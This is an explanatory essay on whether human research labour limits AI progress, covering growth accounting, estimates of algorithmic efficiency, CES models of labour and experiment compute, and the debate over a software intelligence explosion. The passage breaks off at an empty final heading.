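# Human research labour as a limit on AI progress

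## What it means for research labour to limit AI progress

Research labour is the thinking, coding, experiment design and judgement that go into improving artificial intelligence (AI). Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a growing part of it, so a once speculative question now has practical importance: how much faster would AI improve if it supplied the labour of many more researchers? Some forecasters expect progress to speed up many times over, because they think the field moves only as fast as its researchers can work. Others expect a modest change, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and data to train models on, and adding human or AI researchers does not by itself produce more chips.

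### How a model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can improve the next one in three ways. They can use more training compute, which is the computation used to train the model. They can find better algorithms, which here means the model's design, the training method and the code that runs both. Or they can gather more and better data.

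*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By its figures, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match OpenAI's language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026. Effective compute, a common measure of combined progress in compute and algorithms, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

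Researchers work mainly on the algorithms and the data. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, splits their job into coding and everything else, which includes thinking, writing, experiments and talking to colleagues. He puts coding at half of their time, roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training method would help. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, checks for bugs and compares the results. If the change looks promising, she tries it on a bigger model. A method that fails on small models can still work on large ones. One of the five AI company researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of training on human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-2 although it works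 for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Each of these test runs uses experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. According to the people Forethought interviewed, the main constraint on a small experiment is usually the time it takes to code, while large experiments have to wait for chips.

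AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. The computation that runs a trained model is called inference compute, and a company can use it for AI agents that write research code or for something else. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Even a laboratory with no human staff would therefore have to divide its chips between running these AI systems and running tests.

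### What "bottleneck" can mean

People who call labour the bottleneck of AI progress may mean any of three things. The mildest claim is that more labour would speed progress somewhat. A much stronger claim is that only more labour would speed it, so extra chips would achieve nothing. A third is that progress would keep speeding up as more labour was added, with no limit nearby. Evidence for the mildest claim doesn't establish the other two, though it is easy to argue as if it did.

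An imaginary laboratory has enough chips to run 40 experiments a month. Whether an experiment teaches the researchers anything depends on how well they chose the question and whether they caught the bugs. With the present staff, 10 of the 40 experiments teach them something.

Suppose the laboratory now doubles its staff. The chips still run 40 experiments, but each one gets more thought and 14 give useful results. Progress is 40% faster, so more labour helps. If the laboratory had instead kept its old staff and doubled its chips, it would run 80 experiments with less care for each, and perhaps 14 would also give useful results, so labour is not the only thing that could help. Now suppose the laboratory has unlimited staff and the original chips. Nobody can know every result in advance, so assume that even the best-chosen experiments give useful results only half of the time. That makes 20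 a month, which is twice the original pace, and further hiring would not raise it.

The numbers are fictional, and the result depends heavily on the last one. The researchers who spoke to Forethought disagreed about this point. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better choices could help enormously and the ceiling would be far above a factor of two. The ceiling also assumes a fixed stock of chips, so it rises as companies buy more.

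Economists describe the height of such a ceiling using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa, writing about code and the rest of a researcher's work, contrasts left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without the other, with butter and margarine, which easily replace each other. If researchers and chips are like left and right shoes, the ceiling is close, but if they are more like butter and margarine, clever people can make up for missing experiments for a long time.

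The claim that only labour matters is the easiest of the three to reject, because companies pay for both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a company's spending shares reflect how much it expects to gain from another unit of each input, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company would be unlikely to spend most of its money on things other than researchers if it believed extra chips were useless, or to keep paying researchers if it believed extra researchers were useless. Spending shares are little evidence about the ceiling, since they reflect the value of slightly more of each input, not a hundred times more.

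Estimates of the effect of very large increases in research labour are mostly guesses. In March 2024, Forethought asked five interviewees to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. The sample was small and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviewees stressed how unsure they were. Still, their range is consistent with extra labour helping a good deal until something else becomes the limit, long before the gain reaches 900.

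### Four measures of speed

The claim that AI has made research "four times faster" can refer to any of four quantities, each usually smaller than the one before.

The largest measure of speedup from AI is the time saved on a task. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines it as the time a task would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The ratio covers only tasks people chose to do with AI, and they tend to choose those where it helps.

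Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output across all of their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about staff estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, offers a sharp test for one version of it. Imagine that a company could give up its AI tools and in return have all its technical employees do everything X times faster, meetings and thinking included. The uplift is the X at which the company would not care either way. (Having X times as many employees would be worth a good deal less, and some people mean that when they talk about productivity.)

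Uplift falls short of time saved partly because AI speeds up only some of a researcher's work. In an example from METR, a researcher spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times faster, and four hours in meetings, which AI does not speed up. Without AI, the same coding would take 16 hours and the meetings 4, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much as before. This figure is generous because it assumes that extra code is valuable without extra discussion. If each piece of code needs its usual share of meetings, the researcher finishes what used to be eight hours of work in five, a gain of only 1.6 times.

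The other reason is that people take on less valuable tasks when those tasks take less time. Someone who can get a tool built in ten minutes will ask for tools they would never have spent a day on. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work that staff did with Claude, the company's AI model, was work they would not otherwise have done. AI may save a huge amount of time on such a task even if the task has little value. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of what they produced.

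The pace of algorithmic progress is how fast algorithmic efficiency rises compared with an earlier period. It grows by less than researcher uplift unless experiment compute speeds up along with the researchers, because people who work four times as fast on the same chips spend more of their time waiting for results. Redwood Research roughly estimates that a true fourfold uplift would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast.

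The last measure is capability pace, which is how fast the overall abilities of models improve. Part of that improvement comes from larger training runs, and faster research doesn't speed up that part. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the remaining third to training compute. If algorithmic progress becomes 2.15 times as fast and the compute part stays the same, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. The fourfold gain is therefore consistent with a gain of less than half that size in capability pace.

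Figures from a single company can differ for the same reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer and a median staff estimate of about four times the output, but an Anthropic document that Kwa quotes says overall progress has fallen well short of doubling.

The order can break down, most easily at the last step, because capability pace also depends on things other than labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and whose scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new kind of model or a sudden build-out of chips can raise capability pace in a year when researcher uplift has barely changed, so a fast year for capabilities is, on its own, weak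 evidence that AI has sped up its own research.

### Where the dispute came from

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back at least to the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast this as a question about returns, asking how much ability a mind gets back when it invests its abilities in improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues observe that an explosion may not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of some other input. In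 their model, however, a strong enough boost to research from better AI can outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

The modern form of the argument owes much to Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she estimated when computation would become cheap enough to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two years later she moved her median date a decade earlier, as *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) records. The reason she ranked highest was that she had first pictured AI that could do most scientific work, but now thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, but AI that automated this research made the field ten times faster, the work would take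 one year.

One reader objected that Cotra's argument assumed human labour was by far the scarcest input. The reader argued that compute already limited many small experiments and limited work at the largest scale even more. Two of the test results that made progress seem rapid, the reader added, had come from fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques plus an enormous amount of computation. The objection is fair, because Cotra's calculation starts from a tenfold gain in *progress* and doesn't specify how much labour that would take. But it does not show that labour is unimportant, and the reader granted that human work limits how fast hardware and the software for large training runs improve.

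Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's original forecast was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had forecast. Although researchers produce algorithms more directly than any other part of AI progress, this error doesn't settle much about whether their labour is the limit, because staff and computing power grew together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so either could explain the faster improvement.

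Views differ on how much automating research would speed up AI progress. AI 2027 expects that fully automated coding would lead, within about a year, to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Redwood Research treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, so a large boost to labour would bring a real but much smaller acceleration in progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to its own improvement is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one stressed real-world data, which robotics in particular lacks. Ege Erdil, who thinks it reasonable to expect advanced AI to take several decades, doubts that improvements in software alone would set off a runaway acceleration.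 Others expect governments and voters to slow the technology down, as they did with nuclear power.

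## Working out what past progress came from

Suppose that in one year the training compute of the best models grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fifteenfold. To estimate how much each factor contributed, forecasters borrow growth accounting from economists, who use it to split a country's economic growth among its inputs. Because the two factors multiply, forecasters compare the logarithms of their growth, which add up.

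The base-10 logarithm of compute's fivefold growth is 0.70, and that of efficiency's threefold growth is 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Compute therefore gets 0.70/1.18, or 59%, of the credit, and algorithms get 41%. But efficiency growth is hard to measure. If it was sixfold instead, its logarithm would be 0.78, the total would be 1.48, and algorithms would be the larger contributor, with 53%.

The same calculation can test other people's figures. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms and the rest to compute, which requires the logarithm of efficiency growth to be twice the logarithm of compute growth. If compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency has to grow 25-fold.

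The growth rate of compute also changes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies had stopped seeing enough return from larger training runs, and the disappointing reception of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5. In a year when compute only doubled, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would account for 61% of the progress, even though researchers had done no better than before.

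### How fast algorithms have improved

Most of the dispute is about efficiency, which researchers have to infer by comparing models from different dates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results on how well about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They then fitted a formula in which errors fall as models and data sets grow, and a model or data set of a given size achieves more each year. They use that yearly improvement to measure algorithmic progress.

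They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew roughly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, compared with a million-fold gain from compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. When they instead estimated how much each factor had reduced prediction errors, compute's share was 60–95%, so estimates of its contribution vary even within a single data set.

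Their estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the most chips also had the best methods, the formula can credit one for gains that came from the other. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote in an article for Epoch AI that it was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

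Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried a different route. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed a simple relation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

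The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama family. If extra compute adds little capability, any improvement in capability looks like a very large saving of compute. Using Llama 2 to estimate k gives a gain of 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range runs from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was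 about 60-fold.

For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese Qwen series, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40-fold a year. But the rates for individual scores ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critic argued in the comments that a method with such scattered results could not be reliable. When Scher reran the numbers without two models that the critic considered wasteful of compute, the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold, which is a good reason to prefer the median. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

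Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Catching up is easier than leading, because the leader's model can generate training data for a smaller one. His figure also includes gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. Reasoning models raise it further, since they reach high scores partly by using more inference compute, which he didn't count. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Estimating how much a speedup in research would advance the best models requires the rate of progress at the frontier, which is probably lower.

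Other evidence also supports lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices that implies about threefold. But prices mostly reflect the cost of running a model, and running efficiency may not improve at the same rate as training efficiency.

After reviewing the main estimates, Ho guessed that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He added that he might give a different number on another day.

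| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share if compute grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, best models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 53% (0 to 71%) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 59% (30 to 71%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 63 to 72%, if the frontier moved as fast |

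Efficiency has very likely grown several-fold a year. The estimates are too rough to establish whether algorithms or compute contributed more.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

The higher estimates are hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both models are Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and the differences between them look too modest to account for a gain that large.

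Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from by training small models. They began with ablations, replacing one modern component of a Transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so combining the savings claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress.

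Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, such as better data, the total came to less than 100-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate. They suspected that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. To check, they trained Transformers and LSTMs across a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error followed a power law:

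avoidable error = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers gain more from each increase in compute, and a tenfold increase roughly doubles their advantage. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. A Transformer with its newer components removed had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those components gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

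Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the scale of 2023 training runs. They estimate that, at that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cut it by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest changes account for 88% of it.

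On this evidence, a few large ideas mattered far more than many small ones. The 2024 study credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of the gains from algorithms, but it mostly treated the Transformer's advantage as the same at every scale.

The ablation results are direct measurements, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain because it comes from extending the curves to runs more than ten thousand times larger than any in the experiment. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves match the measured results at one point. LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. The work leaves out reasoning models and other advances since 2023.

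If the explanation holds, growth accounting has a deeper problem than imprecise inputs. It treats compute and algorithms as separate contributions, yet much of the measured gain in efficiency would come from applying an old idea on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that use the same methods throughout, with only their compute growing. These models appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, because their advantage over it stays at twofold. Ho concludes that forecasts that treat efficiency as a product of research effort, whether or not they also include compute for experiments as an input, may overstate what effort can do while training runs stay the same size.

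### Better data under another name

Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after they subtract the effect of compute, so it includes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for most of it. Millidge also sees signs that new methods have begun to contribute more, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

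Ho finds much of this convincing. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages, whereas newer ones learn from heavily processed text, much of it written by other models to teach the skills developers want. Companies also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. The clearest example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Part of that saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

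Distillation cannot explain all of the progress. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out the models they knew to be distilled and still found a sixfold yearly gain, though they may have missed some because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using combinations of representative public model recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, compared with only 3.7-fold for the same change in recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

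Changing both together saved about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. At threefold a year, the saving would have been more than 700-fold. Like those of Gundlach and colleagues, these experiments on small models account for only a fraction of the progress that comparisons of released models suggest. Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ for large models, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. They also did not test text written by models or experts, which may matter more for frontier models.

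A large share for data says little against the importance of research labour, because people have to devise the filters, run the comparisons and decide what a model should learn from. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in data look like work that automated researchers could do by trying options and measuring the results. (Whether the supply of good text will run short is a separate question.)

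### Why a large share for algorithms does not make researchers scarce

Two research fields could both have fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency every year, but be limited by different things. In the first, researchers have a long list of good ideas and test each as soon as they have enough chips. In the second, chips stand idle while researchers struggle to think of anything worth testing. Growth accounting would attribute 53% of progress to algorithms in both fields. Doubling the number of researchers would change almost nothing in the first, but could speed up the second a great deal.

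Some real innovations probably could not have been found or recognised without more compute. One contributor to the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed as expensive as it was. The contributor says papers tend to present a method as the product of insight when it really came from trial and error, which depended on affordable compute. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small-scale tests can also understate an innovation's value. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute, so a laboratory with few chips could easily have underrated it.

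Ho, however, observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. That would suggest that research can advance without ever larger training runs, but companies may have been adding compute for experiments over the same period, so it doesn't show that research can advance without more of that.

If compute accounted for a large share of progress, that would be equally weak evidence that researchers don't matter. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on model design kept large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming very slow, rather than reducing the compute they needed. Growth accounting attributes the resulting progress to compute, although the companies could not have used the extra chips without those researchers.

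## Calculating what extra labour achieves with fixed computing power

Growth accounting describes years in which labour and compute grew together. To calculate what would happen if AI supplied far more labour while the stock of chips stayed the same, forecasters need a rule for how the two combine. Economists have a standard one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which they use to relate a country's output to its workers and machines. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For research labour and experiment compute, the formula is:

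Y = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, E is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are multiples of today's level, so they start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters at the start, and labour has weight 1 − a. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and is related to the elasticity of substitution σ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

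Economists measure σ from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and σ is 0.7, firms use about 7% more machinery per worker.

When σ is above 1, a laboratory could make some progress with no experiments. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the product E^a × L^(1−a). Extra labour then always helps, but each addition helps less. With equal weights and fixed compute, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace.

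### Where the ceiling comes from

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. Take equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, with compute fixed at 1. At a thousand times today's labour, L^ρ is 0.25, and at a million times it is 0.06. As labour grows without limit the term vanishes, and only the compute term remains:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

With computing power fixed and ρ at −0.2, adding researchers or making them think faster can raise the pace of progress to at most 32 times today's. The general ceiling is a^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when the weights are equal. With a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. The imaginary laboratory that could at most double its pace corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

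The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights. At the starting point, 1% more labour raises the pace by (1 − a)%. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest effective mix, 1 − a equals labour's share of spending. Salaries are roughly a third of spending, which makes a two thirds rather than a half. This lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4. Davidson uses equal weights because companies pay top researchers very highly while researchers keep asking for more compute, but this is a weak reason for making the weights exactly equal.

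Tasks that still need people can also limit research output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a mix of these tasks and tasks AI can do, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only 5.9 times what the people would produce alone. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so a real laboratory could be limited by its chips well before it reached these limits.

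### Why present data can hardly tell the models apart

The table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve with equal weights and fixed experiment compute.

| Research labour | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| × 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| × 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| × 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| × 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
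| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The thousandfold row is close to the 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought's interviewees considered. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same increase but holds experiment compute constant. (The figure of 900 is generous, since researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.)

At a fourfold gain in labour, which is about what Anthropic's staff reported, the three models' predictions differ by roughly a tenth. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress that precisely. A company that doubled its researchers' output and saw its algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast could not tell whether the ceiling was 6 or 32, or whether there was one at all.

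Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies run better experiments by giving teams randomised amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps with AI labour replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Judging by the table, doubling labour would be far too small a change to reveal σ. But in this formula the effect of abundant labour depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so a company could also learn about that effect by cutting compute. A team with its usual staff and a hundredth of its usual compute would work at 10% of its normal pace if σ were 1, but at only 4% if ρ were −0.4. This test would also be imperfect, because such a team couldn't run large experiments at all.

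### Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing

Without such experiments, forecasters have looked for other evidence about σ. They disagree about the prospect of a software intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves algorithms without needing more hardware. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that one was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this condition most likely fails, because researchers also need data from experiments. Among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both around three- to fourfold a year. If effort and experiments are complements, an acceleration lasts only until compute runs short and more chips are needed.

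How soon that happens depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), which put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch AI considered this low enough for an explosion to end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to estimate σ for AI research from the records of four AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports divergent results from two versions of their model.

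Davidson could not tell where the tenfold limit came from. He reconstructs the argument with a ρ of −0.4, which caps the speed of progress at about six times the current pace. A σ of exactly 0.7 gives a cap of five. These caps limit the speed of progress, not the total. If efficiency now grows threefold a year, a laboratory working at five times that pace would pass a tenfold gain in about five months. The explosion would end sooner only if new ideas also became harder to find, and did so fast enough to bring the pace back down.

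Oberfield and Raval changed the manufacturing figure in the version published in 2021, which puts σ for the whole sector at 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights, that implies ceilings of only 2 to 5. They compared how far factories in places with different wages replaced workers with machines, and found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory. The figure for the sector is higher because factories that rely on machines take business from the others when wages rise.

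The revision helps Epoch AI's case if laboratories resemble factories. However, Oberfield and Raval also calculate that σ lies between their estimate and 1 once technology can change in response to prices, and changing technology is what AI researchers do. They list estimates by other economists that range from 0.5 to 1.6, and a σ of 1 or more means there is no ceiling. The estimates vary partly because economists cannot identify σ from records of inputs and output alone. They also need changes in wages or machine prices that are unrelated to changes in technology, and these are hard to find.

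Epoch AI's second piece of evidence is that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. The table suggests that this is weak evidence, because modest gains in labour would bring modest gains in speed at any of the three values of σ. Epoch AI concedes that all its evidence is of low quality and that σ in AI research could be 1 or more, but it still thinks a software intelligence explosion is unlikely by default.

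### Why a laboratory may not behave like a factory

Davidson first objects that economists' figures come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour thousands of times. He calls the extrapolation "truly heroic" and notes that economists chose the formula more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to evidence. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to his own calculations with σ close to 1.

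Studies over longer periods also tend to find a σ nearer to 1. Davidson's explanation, taken from the economist Chad Jones, is that if a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in each other's way, but in time the managers reorganise production to make use of them. Reorganising an economy takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. However, finding out which new way of working is better could require experiments, which run no faster than the chips allow.

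Another difference is that studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, even infinite labour couldn't produce a sixfold gain. Either the guess is too high or the factory figure is wrong for AI research, and eight responses are too few to tell which.

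### Getting more from the same chips

The strongest objection to comparing AI research to a washing-machine factory is that researchers have more ways to get results from a fixed number of chips than a factory has to increase output from fixed equipment. With abundant labour, they could design each experiment better, stop unpromising ones early, optimise the code so that every run uses less computing power, and test ideas on smaller models.

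Algorithmic progress also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If labour grows a thousandfold and each experiment needs a tenth of the computing power, then with a ρ of −0.4 the pace of progress rises 39-fold, compared with 4.9-fold if the number of experiments stayed the same.

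A sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a given ability soon stop being informative, and that researchers need tests close in size to the largest training runs. If a useful test takes 1% of the compute of the largest run, the number a laboratory can afford is:

number of large tests = 100 × (total compute / compute of the largest run)

A laboratory with four times as much compute as its largest training run needs can run 400 tests that each use 1% of that run's compute. If its total compute then triples while its largest run grows fivefold, it can run only 240 tests at 1% of the new run's compute. Better algorithms don't allow more tests if the laboratory uses the compute they save to train a more capable model.

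Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He also argues that the biggest runs grew faster than the world's total stock of compute for a decade, leaving enough compute for far fewer of these large tests, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. One reader of his essay replied that a single company could still have spent half of its training compute on 500 runs, each a thousandth of the size of its largest, and Davidson was not confident about the history. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also give the sceptic some support, since small tests would have badly understated the Transformer's advantage.

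Davidson's last and, in his view, most important point is that the formula treats research as a chain only as strong as its weakest link. But there may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small tests, writing better software around existing models or having models generate training data. If any of them needs little compute, researchers can switch to it. He shows how research could avoid a ceiling, but he doesn't show that any of these routes would take AI very far.

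### What the history of the field implies

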